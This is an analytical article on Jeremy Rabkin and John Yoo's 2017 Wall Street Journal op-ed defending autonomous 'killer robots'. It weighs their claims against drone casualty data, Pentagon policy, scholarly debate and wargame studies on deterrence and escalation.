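# Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo's 2017 Wall Street Journal op-ed on "killer robots"

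## The open letter, the op-ed and the book in autumn 2017

*‘Killer Robots’ Can Make War Less Awful* is an opinion article that the American law professors Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo published in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2017. They were responding to an open letter from the previous month, in which Elon Musk and other founders of technology companies warned the United Nations about weapons that choose their own targets. Rabkin and Yoo argued that such weapons would make war less destructive and less likely, and that a ban would be almost impossible to verify and would give up an American advantage. A copy of the article on a blog lists only Rabkin as the author.

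Rabkin teaches law at George Mason University in Virginia and previously spent more than two decades in Cornell's government department. Yoo, a law professor at the University of California at Berkeley, is much better known because he wrote the memoranda that gave legal approval to the harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects when he was a Justice Department lawyer under President George W. Bush. In the same month as the op-ed, Rabkin and Yoo published *Striking Power* (2017), a book about robots, cyber weapons and space weapons.

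### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The armed Predator and Reaper drones that the United States has flown over the Middle East and Africa are not autonomous, because a remote human crew watches and decides when to fire. Rabkin and Yoo base much of their case on these remotely piloted drones, and at one point they group the two kinds of weapon together as "robotic warriors—whether remote-controlled or autonomous," so the reader has to keep them apart.

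Rabkin and Yoo quoted the Pentagon's definition correctly but wrongly attributed it to "a 2014 directive". It comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012. The version in force when the op-ed appeared included a change made on 8 May 2017, which only updated titles and references.

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by whether a person or the machine selects the target. The directive's glossary defines "target selection" as deciding that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, is to be engaged. If a person makes that decision, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if the machine then tracks the target, times the shot and homes in on it. If the machine makes the decision, the weapon is autonomous, even if a human supervisor can stop it.

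Autonomous weapons are not new by this definition, which the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share with small variations. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it covers unglamorous systems that have existed for decades. The *Journal* illustrated the op-ed with a common example, the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range.

Some of the op-ed's other examples fit less well. Rabkin and Yoo list small reconnaissance and surveillance robots among the autonomous weapons already in American service, but the directive does not cover unarmed machines. They also list advanced cruise missiles that select their own targets. Bhandari, reporting on the open letter for the science news site SciDev.Net, excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the category. Under the Pentagon's test, a missile is semi-autonomous if an officer chooses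 its target and autonomous if it chooses the target itself.

American policy in 2017 did not forbid autonomous weapons. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not define the phrase. Supervised autonomous weapons could defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Three senior officials had to approve most other autonomous weapons meant to kill or destroy, first before development began and again before the forces received them. The swarming robot tanks that Rabkin and Yoo looked forward to would have needed that approval if they chose their own targets.

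The definition has barely changed since. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that when the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. The 2012 glossary had done the same, so dropping the word made no substantive difference.

A larger revision may be on the way. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but as far as is publicly known, the 2023 wording still stands. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new version should cover software as well as drones and munitions. They say the decision to strike is increasingly made by programs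 that merge sensor data and assign targets to many machines at once, and that a definition people read as being about the drone will miss this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

### The open letter

The signatories addressed their letter to the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which governments negotiate limits on particular kinds of arms. In December 2016 those states had agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of national delegates, to formally discuss autonomous weapons. Its first meeting was due to open on 21 August 2017 but was cancelled because a handful of countries, "most notably Brazil", had not paid their contributions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017).

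Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, organised the letter and released it on 20 August at a large AI conference in Melbourne. The signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. Besides Musk, they included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More founders signed later, so some accounts give 126 or 137 names.

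In the Future of Life Institute's short *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders welcome the expert group, offer it technical advice and regret the cancelled meeting. They ask the delegates to look for ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and limit the instability they could cause. They warn that autonomous weapons would let wars be fought on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can follow, that despots and terrorists could use them against innocent populations, and that hackers could make them misbehave. The letter closes with a plea to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

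The open letter does not contain the word "ban", but the press release from Walsh's university, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), describes the signatories as urging the UN to ban the weapons' use internationally. In the release, Walsh, Russell and Ryan Gariepy, the first founder to sign, also gave their own support to a ban. Many newspaper headlines followed the press release. Within two days, Simonite (2017) called such headlines misleading in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*. The organiser's page later used softer wording, saying that the companies urge the UN "to act on" the weapons.

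The safest reading is that the organiser, Walsh, and several prominent signatories wanted a ban, but that all 116 signed something vaguer. Walsh's 2015 letter, which thousands of researchers signed, had explicitly urged a ban on weapons that "lack meaningful human control", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*.

Rabkin and Yoo reported the request fairly, writing that the technology leaders had urged the UN to pre-empt an arms race by acting at once. But their argument against arms control mainly attacked a ban on development. Many people did want a ban, as did 19 governments. A signatory who would have settled for rules on how armies may use these weapons was closer to Rabkin and Yoo than the tone of either document suggests, since the two professors thought that rules of warfare had worked better than bans. The op-ed does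 not mention hacking, which the founders had listed among their fears.

### The op-ed and what followed it

While the letter was in the news, Human Rights Watch said that some commentators doubted a treaty was feasible, but that none was making a serious case for developing weapons unchecked and without meaningful human control. Within weeks Rabkin and Yoo came close to making that case, though they relied on existing law for the checks. Their article appeared in the *Journal* in September. Encounter Books published *Striking Power* on 12 September and posted an excerpt, titled *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, on 28 September. The expert group finally held its first meeting in Geneva from 13 to 17 November. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch addressed the delegates on 15 November for the campaign against the weapons, and an interview with Yoo came out the same week.

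Rabkin and Yoo argue that Musk and his allies are too quick to predict disaster and overlook how far robotic weapons could defend the United States and save lives. They expect robots to strike with the precision that Predators and Reapers have already shown, unlike the nuclear weapons to which critics compare them. Robots are also cheap, since the Air Force can buy 20 Predators for roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, and they will keep American personnel out of danger. Human soldiers tire and become emotional, which leads to errors and excessive force. Rabkin and Yoo suggest that robots might even help prevent wars. The United States has often stationed small "tripwire" forces at trouble spots, so that an attack on them would draw it into the fighting; with machines at the front line instead, governments would have room to deliberate and negotiate. People will remain responsible, in their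 view, because they will set the robots' targets, missions and operating procedures. If something went wrong, such as a missile-defence system shooting down an airliner, outrage, investigation and reform would follow as they have before, and the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to improve, as Musk knows from Tesla's self-driving cars. Rabkin and Yoo also deny that technology decides whether leaders go to war, since Bush and Obama had roughly the same military and used it very differently. They see a greater risk that America will not intervene at all, and argue that weapons able to hit an arms factory and spare its neighbours would make it easier to intervene. Arms control has mostly failed to stop new weapons, from the crossbow to the nuclear bomb, and they expect robots to be even harder to control because the technology also has civilian uses. The technology that drives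 a car can drive a tank, and a drone can deliver a bomb as easily as an Amazon parcel. They argue that a ban would be almost impossible to verify and would handicap the United States against authoritarian rivals and terrorists. If governments misuse force, they say, the public should blame its elected leaders rather than the weapons.

### What the op-ed leaves out of the book

Much of this comes from *Striking Power*, in places nearly word for word. The op-ed's sentence about reducing the costs that discourage intervention in "humanitarian disasters or civil wars" closely matches one in the book's first chapter. But only one of the book's seven chapters is about robots. Cyber weapons and space weapons have one each, and two more cover the history of the law of war, the second titled "How the Law of War Was Hijacked".

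That title points to the book's most radical proposal, which is to relax the rule of distinction in the law of armed conflict. The rule allows armed forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. A railway or a power station counts as a military object only when it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Rabkin and Yoo think the rule is out of date. Now that drones can put a guided weapon on a particular target, they write in the preface, the law can stop worrying about "the line between targetable military and immune civilian assets".

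Rabkin and Yoo start from the view that the purpose of war is to coerce the enemy. Western countries reluctant to fight have relied on economic sanctions, which work slowly and punish whole populations. Drones and cyber attacks, they argue, could damage an enemy's economy faster and more selectively. If an attacker can force a government to yield by disrupting its financial or transport networks, they expect far less bloodshed than in a war confined to military targets, so they want the law to permit such attacks.

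This is coherent as an argument about the number of people killed directly, but it does not cover the harm that comes afterwards. Precision does not prevent that harm, because a missile that hits exactly the right power station still cuts off electricity to the hospital that depends on it. The proposal also changes what "precise" means. In the op-ed, a precise weapon spares civilian property, whereas in the book, precision is a reason to allow attacks on some of it.

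The op-ed contains none of this. The targets it mentions are an arms factory, terrorists and nuclear-weapons sites, and Rabkin and Yoo even cite rules protecting civilians as the more successful part of arms regulation. They are also more candid in the book's preface, where they accept that if force becomes cheaper and more effective, nations "may turn to force more often to promote desirable ends". That is in tension with the op-ed's promise of a world in which war is less likely.

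The only known published reply to the op-ed is by the columnist Jim Hightower. No letters to the editor are known, although the *Journal*'s letters pages from that September may hold some. Vincent Vitkowsky reviewed the book favourably in *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, written for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. A law professor at the Catholic University of America also discussed the book in an essay.

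## Drones as evidence that robots spare civilians and money

Rabkin and Yoo base their claim that war will become less destructive on the drones already in service. In the Second World War the Allies levelled cities to destroy factories and railways, whereas a drone today can hit a single target building. They say the next generation of weapons will "share many of the same qualities", without the fatigue and emotion of human soldiers, so total destruction should fall.

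### How many civilians the drone strikes killed

Rabkin and Yoo give casualty figures in the book excerpt but not in the op-ed. They count 389 American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, only eleven of them before January 2008. By their count, strikes from 2006 to 2015 killed 158 civilians and 2,789 fighters from the Taliban, al-Qaeda and allied groups. Civilians were therefore about 5.4% of the 2,947 dead.

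Rabkin and Yoo credit these numbers only to "some estimates". The numbers almost certainly come from the Long War Journal, an American website that follows the fight against jihadist groups. An encyclopedia article, *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, gives the site's total as 158 civilians. *Pakistan Strikes*, by the site's editor, Bill Roggio, also starts its casualty record in 2006 and divides the strikes at January 2008, as the excerpt does. Roggio warns that exact numbers are hard to know because the Taliban controlled the area and few reporters worked there.

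Other counts are mostly higher. Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* gives the totals of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that sent its own researchers to the region. Global Issues' *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* (2012) gives the July 2012 count of New America, a Washington think tank. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations averaged the figures of all three trackers. Woods (2013) reported on a secret record in which Pakistani officials in the tribal areas had logged more than 70 strikes. In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) of Columbia Law School counted the deaths from the 2011 strikes again, using the press reports behind the trackers' figures.

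| Count | Years | Dead | Civilians | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rabkin and Yoo | 2006–15 | 2,947 | 158 | 5.4% |
| Three-tracker average, Zenko | 2004–June 2014 | 2,878 | 376 | 13% |
| New America, from Global Issues | 2004–July 2012 | 1,870–2,873 | 293–471 (all not called militants) | 16% |
| Columbia recount, Grut and Shah | 2011 | 456–661 | 72–155 | 16–23% |
| Bureau, from Airwars | 2004–18 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 | 17–24% |
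| Leaked Pakistani record, Woods | 2006–09 | 746 | 147–220 | 20–29% |

The shares in the table pair low civilian estimates with low totals, and high with high. Pairing the Bureau's lowest civilian figure with its highest total, and its highest civilian figure with its lowest total, would widen its range to 11–39%.

New America's 16% needs some care because its database had no category for civilians until August 2012, when it split "others" into "civilian" and "unknown". Its later total for the whole campaign, 245 to 303 civilians, is lower than the number of "others" in 2012, even though the strikes had continued. That later total is roughly 9 to 11% of Zenko's average of about 2,900 dead. Similar sorting explains the 5% in Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign*, which at first seems to confirm the book's figure. *New Light* found only 68 clear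 civilians among 1,372 dead up to June 2010, but it listed 1,098 as militants or suspected militants and could not classify the other 206. If all 206 were civilians, the share would be 20%.

Grut and Shah give four reasons why the trackers disagree. The trackers read different numbers of press reports, and only the Bureau added field investigations and court filings. New America and the Long War Journal sometimes kept early figures that later reports had superseded. All three sometimes left out data from sources they listed. For example, the Long War Journal counted five dead militants in a strike on 15 June 2011, based on a report in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. Two days later *Dawn* identified four of the dead as civilians.

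For all of 2011, the Long War Journal counted 30 civilian deaths in Pakistan and New America counted between 3 and 9, while the Columbia recount found 52 civilians killed whom the sources identified by name. Roggio told Grut and Shah that civilian casualties were not his main focus. New America seems to have raised its figure later. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) lists 53 to 67 civilian deaths for 2011, though that range also includes Yemen and Somalia.

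High counts can also mislead. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* points out that al-Qaeda and the Taliban exploited figures that were probably inflated, and Grut and Shah do not present their own recount as a reliable body count. But the label "militant" is just as unreliable. Of the 330 or more militants Grut and Shah found in the reports for 2011, only 105 were supported by names or independent investigation, and at least 100 were identified only by anonymous officials. According to openDemocracy's *Drone strikes in Pakistan*, researchers at the Bureau could tie only one in 25 of the campaign's dead to al-Qaeda. Many of the rest may have belonged to Taliban factions, so they were not necessarily civilians.

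The leaked record is the most informative check on the book's figure because it covers some of the same years and comes from local officials. The Pakistani officials listed at least 147 civilians for 2006 to 2009. By December 2009, the Long War Journal had counted 94 since 2006, New America 250, and an American official about 20, according to Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009). The Pakistani minimum for four years is almost as high as the book's total for ten. The 5.4% is best read as the bottom of the range, and the true share is quite possibly two to four times as high.

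### The wrong comparison

In 2010, the realistic alternatives to a drone strike in Waziristan, the border region where most of the strikes fell, were a guided bomb from a crewed aircraft, a commando raid, a Pakistani ground offensive, or no attack at all. Nobody proposed to carpet-bomb the region, so it means little that even a share of 20% would look good beside the bombing of Hamburg or Tokyo. Rabkin and Yoo come close to conceding the point when they argue in the excerpt, for legal purposes, that drones "do not differ significantly from long-range artillery, aerial bombing, and ballistic missiles". If that is right, most of the gain since 1944 comes from guided munitions, which crewed aircraft also carry.

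In one rough comparison, drones killed more civilians per strike than modern air power did. In July 2016 the American government estimated that its strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. That is about one civilian death for every seven strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Obama's Secret Wars, Public Record Suggests Far Worse Reality* (2016), compared with one for every 11 international airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2014, based on United Nations data.

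Deaths per strike are a poor measure of precision because they depend heavily on the target. The Conversation's *New data shows drones killed hundreds of Pakistani civilians* reports that 61% of the buildings hit in Pakistan were homes, according to the Bureau's data. A missile that lands exactly on a family house may kill the family. The figures therefore do not prove that drones were less accurate than jets, but they also do not support the idea that removing the pilot makes a strike safer for civilians.

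A drone does give its crew more time than a fast jet does. It can circle for hours while the crew watches who comes and goes and waits for a better moment. Rabkin and Yoo are right to value this advantage.

### Twenty Predators or one F-35

The claim about cost is roughly right on purchase prices. A Predator cost about $4 million to $5 million, and an F-35A ordered in early 2017 cost just under $95 million. But the Air Force received its last Predator in 2011 and retired the type in March 2018, six months after the op-ed. The larger Reaper, which replaced it, cost several times as much, so the price of one F-35 would have bought perhaps six.

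The two aircraft also do different jobs. The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone with two small missiles and little chance against a fighter or modern air defences. An Iraqi MiG shot one down in December 2002. The F-35 is a stealth fighter built to enter defended airspace, and twenty Predators could not replace it in a war with China. The drone is the better buy for circling over a country that cannot shoot back, and it puts no pilot in danger.

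Although drones are called "unmanned," keeping one on patrol around the clock takes well over a hundred people, including mechanics, intelligence analysts, and the pilots and sensor operators who fly it from the ground. An autonomous aircraft might need far fewer, but the price of a Predator is not evidence of that saving, because people still did this work.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

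The argument from precision has the same problem. Modern weapons are very good at hitting the point they are aimed at, but a precise strike also needs someone to choose the right point. In January 2006 CIA missiles struck the village of Damadola, where the agency believed al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was staying. They killed at least 18 people, and American officials later admitted that no al-Qaeda leader was among them. In Kabul in August 2021 a drone crew hit the car it was aiming at and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

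In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan.

Civilian deaths also fell while the aircraft stayed much the same. In the New America data that Just Security published for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, 57 strikes killed at least 98 civilians in 2009, and 39 strikes killed two in 2015. Part of that fall may reflect incomplete reporting. The rest supports Rabkin and Yoo's view that drones can spare civilians, but better choices by the people in charge explain it more easily than better machines do.

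An autonomous weapon would keep the drone's missile and camera but replace the person who picks the target. It might pick targets better or worse than a person does, and the Predator's record can't be used to determine which, because people picked its targets. Rabkin and Yoo's examples of weapons that already kill without a human decision include the land mine, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

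Perez (2019) suggests in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, his Catholic University essay on Rabkin and Yoo's book, that this may be the book's weakest premise. He grants that they build a powerful case for relying more on such weapons, but thinks they lack technical expertise and "seem to treat theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes". He prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. Scharre asks which task a machine is taking over and how complicated its surroundings are. He expects people and machines to fight together, with people judging whether a target justifies the harm to civilians and stepping in when circumstances change.

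Perez also fears that if a country needs fewer citizen soldiers because it fights with robots, its leaders will need less public support for war, and perhaps for anything else. He calls this a Cassandra's tale and does not claim to have proved it.

### Is a tank easier than a car?

Self-driving cars are Rabkin and Yoo's main evidence that machines can make such judgements. In the excerpt they report that Google's system had driven more than half a million miles without an accident. They also report that Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and that 32,000 people die doing so. That is one death for every 94 million miles, so half a million miles was far too short a test to show that the car was less likely to kill someone.

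The evidence is much better now, and it supports their optimism about cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven many millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. According to its own safety analyses, its cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Driverless cars have still had trouble at roadworks and emergency scenes.

Yoo went further in an interview with Weingarten (2017), *John Yoo on Killer Robots, Space Weapons, and The Future of Warfare*. He said a tank could use the same kind of software as the Google car, and that the tank's task is "actually much easier". He argued that a car in a city has to notice a grandmother crossing against the light, a poodle and a bicycle, while a tank only has to tell enemy soldiers from allied ones, read the terrain, shoot the enemy and avoid being hit.

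Yoo makes the tank's task seem easier by leaving out civilians. The grandmother is still there when a tank drives down her street, and the rule of distinction exists to protect people like her. A car can treat everyone as someone to avoid, and when in doubt it can usually slow down or stop. A tank has to distinguish the people it may shoot from those it may not, and the enemy may destroy it if it delays.

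The enemy will also try to make the sorting fail. Soldiers hide, camouflage their vehicles and set up decoys, and some fight in civilian clothes. Once they learn which features a tank's software looks for, they will change them. Waymo's safety record comes from streets where nobody has an incentive to fool the software. Other drivers may be careless, but they do not want a crash, and they mostly follow published rules on roads the company has mapped and driven many times. In a desert battle between two armoured forces, with no civilians for miles, Yoo could still be right.

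### Tired soldiers and imperfect machines

Heller's 2023 article collects better evidence for Rabkin and Yoo's remark about fatigue and emotion than they gave. In an Army study that simulated combat, a quarter of 2,000 soldiers failed to reach the minimum marksmanship standard of 23 hits out of 40. In another study, soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target after 49 minutes of demanding mental work. In a group of sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to fire on people nobody could positively identify as combatants. Severe stress impaired Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol or sedatives would have. Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit and kick non-combatants.

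Heller concludes that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist. He answers the objection that only a human can show mercy by arguing that compassion cannot prevent accidental or mistaken killings, which account for most civilian deaths in combat. He also doubts that training can correct soldiers' biases, since the Army has tried with little success.

This is a strong case against trusting exhausted infantry, but it applies less well to drone crews, who sit far from the battlefield and do not fear for their lives. The crew in Kabul went wrong because they expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and ignored signs that they had the wrong car. Remote control has already removed some of the failings on Heller's list, so switching to autonomy would bring a smaller gain than his figures for soldiers under fire suggest.

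Heller's evidence for the machines is weaker, and his critics focus on it. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accept that people behave badly in war, but object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined machine. They write that computer vision still handles bad weather, odd angles and human behaviour poorly, and that data slightly different from what a system trained on can cause errors. They trace two of Heller's accuracy figures, both close to 95%, to companies selling the products. One comes from a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

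A 95% accuracy rate, even if it is real, could be disastrous in a town, because the share of targets who are innocent depends on how many civilians are around. If ten fighters are hiding among 990 civilians and a machine classifies 95% of each group correctly, it will mark nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians as targets. About five of every six targets will be innocent. A soldier with the same accuracy would do just as badly.

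Heller agrees in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nobody should take the companies' word for it. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it follows the law at least as well as human soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove that it does. He thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that passing it in close fighting in dense cities may take decades or never happen. He still expects machines to improve faster than people, partly because they can train without rest and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death.

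Schwarz and Renic call that expectation "an article of faith". They also doubt that people and machines can be scored on the same scale, because the law of war assumes someone who understands what killing means. Heller answers that this reasoning would rule out a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians. His standard, whether a weapon reduces civilian deaths, is better for judging the op-ed, since Rabkin and Yoo promise less destruction and make no claim about moral understanding. But they omit his conditions, and the robot tank that Yoo considers easy would face its hardest test in the setting where Heller is least hopeful.

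### Evidence from current wars

Recent wars have not yet provided the comparison Heller asks for. In 2023 Heller listed Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as places where forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. He added that it was unclear whether the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher had ever flown without human supervision. His newer example is a Ukrainian quadcopter that pursues a target on its own after locking on. If a person picked the target, the example shows that the quadcopter can track it but is no evidence that it can tell a soldier from a civilian. In their 2025 exchange, neither Heller nor Schwarz and Renic give a measured error rate for an autonomous weapon in combat. Marta Bo, another participant, pointed out that good statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking.

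More is known about software that proposes targets for people to approve. Bo worries that people will simply trust it, and Heller finds "significant cause for concern" in Israel's use of two such systems, Lavender and Gospel. He adds that people can also make things worse by ignoring the software when it is right. Schwarz and Renic describe users of the Pentagon's Project Maven who could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, whereas a Predator crew could watch a single house for hours.

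## Whether robots make war rarer, and who answers for their mistakes

Rabkin and Yoo promise that robots will make war less likely and less destructive. Their main argument for this concerns the soldiers the United States stations where it fears an attack.

### The tripwire

A tripwire force deters an invasion that it is too small to stop. Thomas Schelling's classic account, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), is that the American garrison in West Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have left Washington no choice but to fight. Rabkin and Yoo call such troops "initial sacrifices" and want robots to replace them so that leaders have room to negotiate after an attack.

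But a tripwire works by removing the room to deliberate. An enemy who expects Washington to deliberate calmly after the first attack has less reason to fear making it. Rabkin and Yoo consider only what happens after the attack, not whether robots would make it more likely.

A wargame that RAND, an American research institute, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) gives some support to this worry. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing people with machines might not look like a weaker commitment. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. That could restore the tripwire, since a robot that fires back by itself makes the response automatic again, but it would also bring back the danger that Rabkin and Yoo want to remove. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to unintended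 escalation.

In early 2023 the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is reassuring about how people plan in a crisis, but it is weak evidence about machines that react to each other faster than people can follow.

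### What leaders do when they lose a machine

The best evidence for the calming effect Rabkin and Yoo describe comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and commander of an Air Force reserve squadron. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he presented 28 people with military experience with a crisis between two invented countries, one of them an American ally. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the enemy shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

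None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. One of these teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said the gloves were off.

Seven teams are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued.

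Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States answered with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) concludes that the two countries avoided a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. But Trump had airstrikes ready and said he cancelled them ten minutes beforehand because of how many Iranians they would kill.

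These cases differ from a tripwire. Lin-Greenberg's teams lost a reconnaissance aircraft in a limited crisis, whereas a tripwire force stands where an enemy may want to take territory. If North Korean troops overran a line of robots on the border, they would soon be killing South Koreans, and Washington would be weighing those deaths as well as the lost equipment.

But because people care less about machines, enemies shoot at them more readily, as Lin-Greenberg found in a further wargame. When he later asked officers about two equally threatening aircraft, they were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Shahed 129 than a crewed Su-25. Robots at the front line could therefore lead to more first shots, though each would be less likely to start a war.

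When players in Lin-Greenberg's research could send either a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed version of it, some chose the crewed bomber because risking people showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both.

### Cheaper interventions

Rabkin and Yoo also hope that robots will "reduce the costs that discourage" America and its allies from intervening in civil wars and humanitarian disasters. This is compatible with the tripwire argument, because a tripwire concerns wars that an enemy starts and an intervention is a war that the United States chooses to join. Both arguments depend on the fact that losing a machine hurts less than losing a soldier. If that calms a president who has just lost a robot, it also makes sending one easier. Robots could therefore make some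 wars rarer and others more common, and Rabkin and Yoo do not compare the two effects.

Rabkin and Yoo try to avoid the problem by arguing that war depends much more on leaders than on technology. Taken strictly, that would also mean robots do little to encourage the interventions Rabkin and Yoo want. In the book excerpt, they quote P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, who predicted that as unmanned systems spread, "we'll become more likely to use force." They reply that drones are lawful and precise, but that doesn't address how often countries will use force.

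Yoo gave a better answer in his interview with Weingarten. He said that America and its allies are likely to use force too little, so threats grow until the only choices left are to do nothing or to invade. His example was North Korea, where a conventional attack on the nuclear sites could lead to a million civilian casualties in Seoul. Drones patrolling nearby could instead shoot down missiles just after launch, when they are slowest. Yoo hopes that if countries use such options early, there will be "less conflict" and fewer wars with thousands of casualties.

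This reconciles the two claims, since many small uses of force could prevent a few large ones, but Yoo offers little evidence that they do. His best example is Stuxnet, the computer virus that set back Iran's nuclear programme by several years without killing anyone. But American bombers still struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The effect of robots on the total harm from military interventions depends partly on how many more interventions they lead to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that robots cut the harm done by an average intervention by 60%. Total harm would stay the same if there were 2.5 times as many interventions (2.5 × 0.4 = 1) and rise by 20% if there were three times as many (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). Yoo's argument also counts the harm avoided when early strikes prevent large wars. With three times as many interventions, that avoided harm would have to exceed 20% of the old total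 for the world to be better off.

If greater precision cuts the harm per intervention by 80%, the number of interventions can grow fivefold before total harm rises. If it cuts the harm by 90%, the number can grow tenfold. Nobody knows the real figures, but a large enough gain in precision could offset a lot of extra fighting.

### How much easier do drones make it?

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested whether drones make the public more willing to go to war. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Amazon's online labour market and gave each one of twelve mock news stories about a planned attack in Yemen. The stories differed in the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, punishing a foreign state, stopping mass killings or saving a government from overthrow). About 300 people read each story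 and rated their support on a four-point scale.

Readers supported drone strikes more than ground troops for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killings, the kind of mission Rabkin and Yoo most want to make easier. The differences were small, roughly the size of the gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip opinion when the country is almost evenly split but would not make an unpopular war popular.

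Even that may overstate the effect of drones on public support. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that people who read about a drone strike also guess that the mission would be especially dangerous for troops. They repeated the design in three experiments but led participants to believe the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for drone strikes and ground missions no longer differed.

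Walsh and Schulzke expect autonomy to add little, because drone pilots are already safe. That makes sense for aircraft, but a robot tank would replace a crew who are in danger today. For ground forces, the comparison between drones and troops is therefore more relevant, and the evidence on it is mixed.

These surveys measure voters' views, but presidents and their advisers decide whether to launch a strike. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American presidents and national security officials are also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) develops the point, adding seven survey experiments and historical case studies to the wargames. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that drones increase "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force," but that so far the clashes have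 not necessarily escalated. He warns of a moral hazard in which leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations. He leaves open what will change as drones become more autonomous.

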